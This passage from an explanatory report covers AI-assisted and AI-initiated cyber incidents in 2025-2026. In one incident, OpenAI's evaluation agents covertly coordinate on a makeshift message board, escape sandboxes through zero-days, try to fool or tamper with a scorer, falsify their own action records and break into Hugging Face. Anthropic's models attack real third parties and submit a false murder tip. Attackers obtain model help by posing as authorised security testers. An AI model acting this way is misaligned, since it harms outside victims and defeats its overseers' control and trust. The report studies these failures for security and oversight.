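A misconfiguration in the range's router also made the test easier than AISI intended. It let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, as a real attacker would have to. The models still had no login credentials. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also switched off one of Windows' security features, which did not work well in the simulation. Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to what it found. The network was small and used no cloud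 services, which most companies now depend on.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models, because better software around them, larger budgets or a human guide could all improve their results. But it would be wrong to apply it to their chances against a real company, where they might meet a security team and would have to find their own way in.

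Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks on their own. Part of his reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, is that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

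### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a few cases. The company had noticed the campaign in September and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

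Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers had built a system that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs that could look innocent on their own, and passed them to Claude. They told Claude it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for instance to approve the move from exploring a network to exploiting it.

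The 80% to 90% figure is Claude's share of the labour, not a measure of how independent the campaign was of people. The attackers chose the targets, built the system and made the decisions that the rest of the campaign depended on.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

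Outside researchers had doubts about Anthropic's account. The company published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses used in the attack, that would let other companies look for the same intruder or check the story. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic also corrected its first description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. These objections mainly concern the campaign's size and novelty. They give little reason to doubt that it happened, since Anthropic could see how the accounts were using its model.

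### The campaign against Taiwan's government

Dream, an Israeli security company, described a July 2026 hacking campaign in which attackers used AI agents against a government. Dream did not name the government, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan's. The company said it had recovered the attackers' whole working area, including records left by their agents. It reported that over four days the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and took about 2,500 personnel records. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*, the agents stole records from the justice ministry and scanned the nuclear safety agency for weaknesses.

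Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed on 13 August that hackers had attacked its agencies in July with the help of AI agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program. It said the attack came from overseas and the affected agencies had dealt with it. The only figures on the attack's extent come from the company Dream, which declined to share its data with Reuters. The ministry did not confirm those figures.

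Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that Dream's researchers found internal messages in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and thought the operators were probably connected to that country. Neither Dream nor the ministry named a culprit. The script is weak evidence of who ordered the attacks, because an attacker can choose which script to use.

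Accounts also differ over how much the agents did alone. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, said this was believed to be the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). The ministry described a mix of conventional hacking and work by agents. Kevin Surace of the security company TokenCore preferred the term "near-autonomous". He pointed out in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* that people had chosen the targets, set the objectives and reportedly persuaded the model that it was taking part in an authorised security test.

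The persuasion resembles what Anthropic described eight months earlier. Security firms run authorised attacks on their clients, so a model that refused all such work would be useless to them, but the model usually can't check whether the client has agreed. Surace also noted that the weaknesses were ordinary. For example, an interface that required no login exposed employees' names and usernames. The campaign does not seem to have needed the kind of original research that AISI later saw on Zero Energy.

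### Attacks with ARTEX

By November 2026 agents had become a tool for ordinary crime. On 13 November the FBI warned that various attackers had been using ARTEX, a harness for attacking networks, since at least August. ARTEX turns an operator's instructions into tasks for several agents. It has no model of its own, so the operator connects it to one from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Its creator released it in July as a tool for authorised testing.

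Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). In one campaign, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. ARTEX was particularly effective against systems companies tend to overlook, such as supplier portals and old services.

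The reports disagree about another campaign, involving a backup service from the software company ConnectWise. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the compromise gave access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that the figure refers to attempts to sign in, not confirmed breaches. More than 1,600 ARTEX control panels were publicly visible by early November, but that count does not show how many of them criminals were using.

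Amazon caught AI agents in decoy systems it had set up to attract attackers, and attributed the activity to ARTEX with moderate confidence. The agents were searching for credentials to commercial AI models, and their operators used stolen ones to pay for further searches. Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. An agent's own log is poor evidence of a breach, given how often Claude had invented successes in 2025.

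The FBI found that most of the ARTEX operators whose systems it examined were using Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These models were cheap and capable enough, and showed no noticeable tendency to refuse when an operator presented the work as a security test. Many attackers apparently did not need a model like Mythos Preview or Astra. Measures of the best models can therefore mislead readers about the attacks that most organisations face, which depend more on which models are cheap and will comply.

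ARTEX's creator withdrew the program from the software site GitHub in October, but copies, adapted versions and a commercial edition stayed in circulation.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In June 2024, US officials thought AI was giving defenders a clear advantage, according to FedScoop's *AI fuels rise in attacks from 'unsophisticated threat actors'* (2024). Their examples were modest, such as drafting alerts faster and filtering large amounts of data. They already expected AI to raise beginners to an intermediate level. Attacks since then have strengthened the case that AI helps attackers, and the case that it helps defenders now rests on more ambitious uses than drafting.

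AI agents let attackers work faster and in greater numbers. The FBI judged that ARTEX lets small groups run several campaigns at once and people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. Matt Hartman of the cybersecurity company Merlin Group thought the Taiwan campaign's economics mattered more than its autonomy, because the operators used publicly available software, whereas a state might once have had to develop its own. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that a 100-million-token run on an AISI range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model is less capable, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

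An official at GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, was more cautious in BCS's *Securing the age of AI*. The official said that many attackers, like businesses, want speed and lower costs, and that AI lets them move "faster, not necessarily smarter". This fits the Taiwan and ARTEX attacks, which relied heavily on familiar weaknesses. It fits Zero Energy less well, because the models had to devise techniques for obstacles that no one had prepared them for.

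Defenders can use the same abilities on their own systems before an attacker does, and they have far better information. They can give a model their source code and settings, let it search for weeks, and fix whatever it finds. AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. It said other defenders had also reported significant advances in finding weaknesses with recent models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. AISI's exercise is direct evidence that models can help a defender, but it was small, and the team had unusual expertise and early access to models. It doesn't show whether an ordinary company would find the flaws or have the staff to fix them.

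An invented company shows why the answer may depend on quite ordinary housekeeping. Suppose it has 50 systems connected to the internet. It keeps track of 45, each with a 2% chance of containing a flaw that an agent could exploit, and has forgotten about five, each with a 10% chance. If the flaws are independent, the chance that an attacker can find at least one is

1 − 0.98^45 × 0.90^5 ≈ 76%

If the company uses AI to review the systems it knows about, and cuts the risk in each to 0.5%, the chance falls from 76% to 53%. Taking the five forgotten systems offline, without the AI review, would reduce it to 60%. Doing both would reduce it to 20%. The review can't fix a system that no one remembers to include, and the FBI found that ARTEX does best against such systems.

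Haigh gave British organisations similar advice. He told them to keep track of what they connect to the internet and who owns it, remove what does not need to be there, and patch weaknesses within hours. He acknowledged that none of this was new. Prompt patching would still be too late if an intruder gains privileged access in three hours, so he also recommended continuous monitoring and plans for isolating and restoring affected systems. Defenders who monitor their systems have a fair chance of detecting ARTEX because it produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, but its speed leaves them little time to coordinate a response.

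How long defenders have to prepare depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numerical values that make it work, so anyone with enough computing power can run it and remove its safeguards. Developers have begun restricting access to the most capable models, but this keeps an ability from most attackers only until an open-weight model matches it. AISI found in 2026 that recent open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

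If open models lag by four to seven months, one with abilities similar to those of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027. Haigh said only that this was likely during 2027. AISI had warned that its measurements did not predict whether open models would repeat the sudden gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it is just as uncertain whether they will repeat Astra's.

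## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, May to August 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a control incident because, unlike in the attacks by spies and criminals, nobody had directed the agents to carry it out. OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym, which gives an agent real software with a particular weakness and asks it to exploit that weakness to capture a flag. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 production workers (the programs that process datasets for the site's users) and copied four private code repositories.

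Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. METR produced its report with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Notes in a shared service

The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but programming tasks often need packages, which are ready-made software that programmers normally download. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, and let agents fetch packages from it. Many of the test environments used the same login.

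On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that required files in Google Drive, which it could not reach. After a long search for another way, it tried to attack Artifactory to get internet access. It failed, but it left a file in the service. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that it could not reach either. It reasoned that some other agent might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board. The shared login let them do this without exploiting a flaw.

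By 26 May, OpenAI's agents had run into blocked tasks, built a message board and used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with the help of information from the board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and some cases of forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated project found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed publicly. They used the tokens to create a repository on the site and set up a relay for web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode led to the July break-in.

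### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym used another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator access. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual scanning of the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI's report gives no reason for this advice.

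The agents kept their administrator access for another week. Late on 4 July, their heavy use crashed Artifactory. Responders discovered the takeover the next day and shut the service down. OpenAI then built a fresh copy, removed the shared login from new test environments and blocked the flaws it knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the message board existed, or recognize the importance of the agents' communication. But responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen an agent using it in May.

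The repair also fixed only part of the problem. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the old messages, but OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the later attack during the weeks when the board and the internet route were available. The company later found in its training records that training had rewarded some agents for improvising channels of this kind. The more serious exchanges, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more frequent over one training run. The model could therefore create such channels again on a service with no old messages.

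### From the test network to Hugging Face

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the new copy of Artifactory came online. By that afternoon they had also found a new way to leave notes. Most of them came to use a board started by an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the weakness it was supposed to exploit could not yield the flag, and it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

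The next morning, a second agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget took over PHASEONE10841's notes and began assigning work to others. It sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents developed rules that let an agent claim ownership of a shared file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

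On 9 July, an agent got out of its sandbox and used Artifactory to bypass OpenAI's limits on outgoing connections. Agents also took over an application that required no login, run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base on the internet. Modal confirmed that the agents had not compromised its own platform. On 10 July, an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

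The break-in began early on 11 July. An agent uploaded a dataset designed to exploit a flaw in Hugging Face's processing software, and the server disclosed some of its credentials. Hundreds of agents left other projects to join. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face worker for the first time. In under 13 hours, the agents went from a single worker to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of machines that run as one system). They read private data and used stolen credentials to get round the network protection on Hugging Face's source code. On 13 July they modified a private repository and proposed a change to the code, but the change never entered a product.

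Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority ever used the board. This suggests that finding the board strongly affected what an agent did, but the agents that found it were not typical. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part if their task was hard and they had worked on it for a long time, so the others might not have joined at the same rate.

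At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process ended them, but does not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts security signals from routine noise. On 16 July, the company announced the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reporting unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It found no sign that the attacker had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download. It also informed law enforcement. At that point, the company did not yet know whose agents were responsible or which model they ran on.

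To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the logs because they were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. It did not name the providers, though they were probably American. The difficulty was already public when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) appeared on 20 July, a day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

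Incident responders and attackers may submit the same commands, so a filter based only on a request's content can't distinguish between them. The 2025 espionage campaign showed that a provider can't simply take the user's word either. Providers can, however, check who their users are in advance, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users after the incident. METR's investigators had the same problem at OpenAI, where the company's cyber filters interfered with their analysis until it gave them a version without the filters, which METR calls crucial to the work.

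Most victims would have no such arrangement in the first hours of an attack. Hugging Face advises organisations to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to check it before they need it. Running the model themselves also keeps the attacker's data, and any stolen credentials in the logs, on their own systems. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

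OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards to test it. Hugging Face had guessed instead that the attacker was using either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open model without restrictions.

### How OpenAI discovered its part

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's research network. Agents had again gained control of parts of it, some of them using key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs that day, 22 days after the June alert.

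On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and its records of the attack included OpenAI's Artifactory address. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on its systems without OpenAI's help. One of the main takeaways in Fortune's later article, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), was that OpenAI had not known its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

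OpenAI also corrected its description of the models. The announcement attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like a forthcoming product. A week later, OpenAI said the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. METR estimates that this prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. The prototype was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

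GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part, but one of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face worker and others read protected data. Customers could already use this model, though with stronger safeguards than OpenAI applied in the evaluation. The 5% share does not show that the model was less likely to attack, because the reports do not give the number of agents of each kind that OpenAI launched. METR had no mandate to examine whether the prototype had indirectly influenced OpenAI's products, for instance by generating training data for other models.

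### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's first explanation was that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions. Press reports repeated this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, for example, described a break-in to steal the solutions to a benchmark. In its disclosure, Hugging Face had offered no motive and had described the intruder as it would any attacker, since it had no reason yet to suspect a test.

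METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many of them already had the answer to their task. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary on Redwood's website, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness.

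Hundreds of agents therefore tried to make a false solution look genuine. Some tried to swap the program they were supposed to attack for an easier one, and others looked for ways to interfere with the scorer. Agents also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, mostly to fool the scorer rather than people. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show how the scoring worked.

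OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. As far as METR could tell, the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they had worked out. But because they expected a check, they put most of their effort into getting round it, and attacked another company to learn how to do so.

METR's figures on motive come from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model labelled the motives in each agent's reasoning, and an agent could have more than one. It labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records from private datasets. When it had to choose a main motive, it picked the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully and considers the two motives often hard to separate. Its account therefore differs less from OpenAI's than it first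 appears to, since both describe agents trying to score well without doing the task as intended. But METR's account explains why agents that already had their flags kept going.

Neither motive fully explains why some agents gave up their own chances to help the rest. Several crashed or ended their own runs to test an idea for the board. One of them wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Many of these agents thought they were bound to fail because the scorer would detect that they had come across the flag improperly, but they could have stopped instead of helping. OpenAI thinks that rewarding models in training for helping one another through an official tool also led them to do so through unofficial channels. One of its researchers suggested to METR that this training might explain why agents accepted assignments from their peers, but METR's agreement with OpenAI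 did not cover that question.

METR sampled transcripts to check whether the agents had misunderstood what their task allowed, and found none in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Scruples sometimes changed what agents did. One agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another considered using a compromised email account to ask a researcher for access to a private dataset, but first asked the board for consent. A peer vetoed the email as social engineering and the agent obeyed, though both were using a hacked application at the time.

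Such restraint was rare, and METR found no agent that alerted a person. In its search of about 1,300 transcripts, at most six agents considered doing so.

### What the outside investigators could examine

Two METR employees and one Redwood employee, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning, and they spoke to nine researchers in some depth. METR believes it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the main week. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 in credits.

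OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material dated from 7 July or later. They therefore could not assess the warnings in May or the later takeover of OpenAI's own network. Their agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of the company's own investigation. They were not asked to examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. They could not run the prototype because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

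OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledged that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their choices in drafting and negotiating the text, but it stands by its findings.

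The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise them. METR found that the model made errors and described some agents' conduct too charitably, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. The account of the main events is fairly reliable, because the board's messages, the transcripts and OpenAI's own timeline largely agree. Percentages that depend on the model's labels, including those for motive, are less reliable.

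METR praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong criticized OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter argued that a neutral body should have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, and should control what it publishes. If companies will not agree to that, the commenter said, the law should require it for serious incidents. The criticism of OpenAI's own conduct is fair, because the agreement did not cover the decisions that allowed the attack. It carries less weight against the findings on the agents, for which METR had unusually good evidence.

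### Security, alignment and the charge of carelessness

OpenAI draws separate lessons for security and for alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. On security, it concedes that agents could get around the ban on direct internet access by exploiting services they were allowed to use. On alignment, it calls the agents' behaviour misaligned and attributes it to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents.

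There is good evidence that impossible tasks mattered. Tasks that no model has solved make up 22% of ExploitGym, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible by the intended method. Both the 22% figure and this estimate could be right if models have solved some of these impossible tasks in other ways.

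OpenAI's own timeline makes it hard to accept its description of the combination as "rare and unexpected". In May, agents had left notes for one another because their tasks were blocked, and by 27 June responders knew that agents in this same evaluation were using the board to get further into the network. The scale of the July attack may well have been unexpected, but the behaviours involved were already familiar. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

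This supports the view of critics such as McCallion that such tests were carelessly run. OpenAI had given many test environments the same login to one service, and a large share of the tasks had no known solution. It monitored models' reasoning mainly when its staff used them for programming, not in research of this kind. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

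The agents got out through zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in Artifactory, which is a better defence of OpenAI's conduct in May and June than in July. By 7 July, OpenAI knew that agents had found such flaws and taken control of Artifactory. It fixed those flaws, then gave tens of thousands of new agents access to the same service, despite having good reason to suspect that they would find another.

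OpenAI also points out that its products have protections that the evaluation lacked. In preliminary experiments, the standard instructions and harness of its programming agent cut the rate of attacks on systems outside the task by more than 99%. METR did not examine the filters, but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. This is more reassuring for customers than for companies like Hugging Face, because laboratories will go on testing models with these protections switched off.

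Fortune noted that OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to look only at a single week in July. By the end of August, no outsider had examined why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, or who decided that it was safe to resume on 7 July. OpenAI also removed from METR's report some details of how it had trained and used the prototype, so outsiders can't easily judge whether its other models have learned the same behavior.

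## Other incidents disclosed in 2026 and the dispute over their cause

After OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records for similar incidents. It found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cyber evaluations, and in August it found a fourth case. A misconfiguration had given these agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of a test network. Commentators have since disagreed over whether to blame the people who set up the tests or the models that carried on attacking.

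### The three cases of 30 July

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. It sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the cases on 30 July.

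All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that the security company Irregular had built for Anthropic. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but did not specify which systems it could attack. Neither company knew that the test machines could reach the internet, and Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the companies. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products, but they still had their safety training.

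Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In four runs, it made no progress, searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name, whose application was on the internet. It attacked that company instead. In the run Anthropic later studied most closely, Claude found 433 users, downloaded their email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account. It stopped only when the application no longer responded.

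Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling an invented company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that the company would install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, so it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with and tried to get money to pay for one, before finding a free provider that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors that install new packages to check for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter the vendor's database.

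The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The test environment shut down its target machine after 24 hours, partway through the exercise. The model then scanned roughly 9,000 targets in search of an alternative and broke into one company's application by well-known methods, such as reading credentials from an exposed page. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company outside the exercise and stopped.

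Fortune (2026) reported that the models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment. Anthropic described an open path, which it contrasted with the zero-day that OpenAI's agents had used. It called the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped by itself, but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

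### The fourth case and Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic had used AI agents to search its records in July, but they missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September.

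An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it the same network address as another machine. It recognised that the task was impossible and tried to end it with a command, but another misconfiguration stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it looked for other ways to continue and found a machine belonging to a third party. It used a password stored on that machine to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. It stopped when it ran out of tokens.

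Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

In the same report, Anthropic revised its July explanation that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. It had based this largely on what the models wrote as they worked, and now considers the claim too strong to rest on their own account. After further tests, it identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, meaning that they were willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen both in earlier models, but with less serious consequences.

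### The false tip and other actions on public websites

On 9 October Anthropic reported more cases, which it considers much less severe. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) divides them into four kinds. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

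In the best-known case, which involved the Philadelphia police, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com and submitted a form about a real killing, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" in the area. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

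The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Police found no evidence of unauthorised access to their systems. They did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, nine days after the company discovered it and 81 days after the event. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

Whether this was a control incident depends on whether Claude broke an implicit rule. Filling in a form is an ordinary thing to do on a web page, and nobody had told Claude not to, but most people would know without being told that they shouldn't submit an invented example to a murder tip line. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* notes that Pennsylvania generally treats knowingly giving police a false report as a misdemeanour, although the law refers to "a person".

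Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to persistence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). This explanation does not fit the false tip well, because nothing seems to have been blocking Claude. It seems more likely that Claude failed to consider who would receive the form.

Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, and the department did not process them, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian report based on Bloomberg's.

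OpenAI had similar cases. In September it disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. Its agents had interacted in unforeseen ways with the websites of US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and had posted material publicly on GitHub. Transluce, a research laboratory, recorded a simple, unsuccessful attack on the Education Department's website. The Insider describes the agents responsible only as presumably linked to OpenAI, so the company's involvement is less certain than in the cases it has acknowledged. An OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian health data portal was more serious than any of these.

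### Which barriers the agents broke

The table compares the cases whose dates are at least roughly known and includes the Hugging Face break-in for contrast. Anthropic's July statement gives a date only for the earliest of its incidents, which it places in April. The date for the internal research model's case comes from the model's own reasoning, which gave the month as June.

| Date of event (2026) | Date of disclosure | Delay | Model | Party affected | Barrier around the agent | Stated cause |
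|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9 September | 7 to 8 months | Early Claude Opus 4.6 | An unnamed third party | Open internet connection | Misconfiguration, including a command for giving up that did not work |
| April or later | 30 July | Up to 4 months | Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Open internet connection | Misconfiguration; Anthropic later added recklessness |
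| April or later | 30 July | Up to 4 months | Claude Mythos 5 | A security vendor, and 14 other systems that ran the package | Open internet connection | Misconfiguration; Anthropic later added biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Apparently June | 30 July | 1 to 2 months | Anthropic's internal research model | One company | Open internet connection | Misconfiguration; Anthropic later added biased reasoning |
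| 11–13 July | 21 July, by OpenAI | 10 days from the start | OpenAI's research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face | Broken with zero-days | Impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents |
| 18 July | 9 October | 83 days | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Philadelphia police | No rule against submitting forms | Instructions that did not rule out forms |

Most of the delay in disclosing Anthropic's cases came before the company noticed them. It published the July incidents within a week of finding them. The false tip went unnoticed for 72 of the 83 days before the company disclosed it.

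"Open" in the table describes only the barrier around the test. The agents still had to get past the victims' own barriers, which they did using weak passwords, stolen credentials and common software flaws.

The type of barrier is also a poor guide to the harm done. Several of the minor cases in the October report involved limits that were working, such as a fee or a restriction in Claude's web-reading tool, while Anthropic's most harmful cases began with a connection that somebody had left open. The type of barrier also doesn't show whether the agent would have stopped if it had understood what it was doing.

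### The case for blaming the set-up

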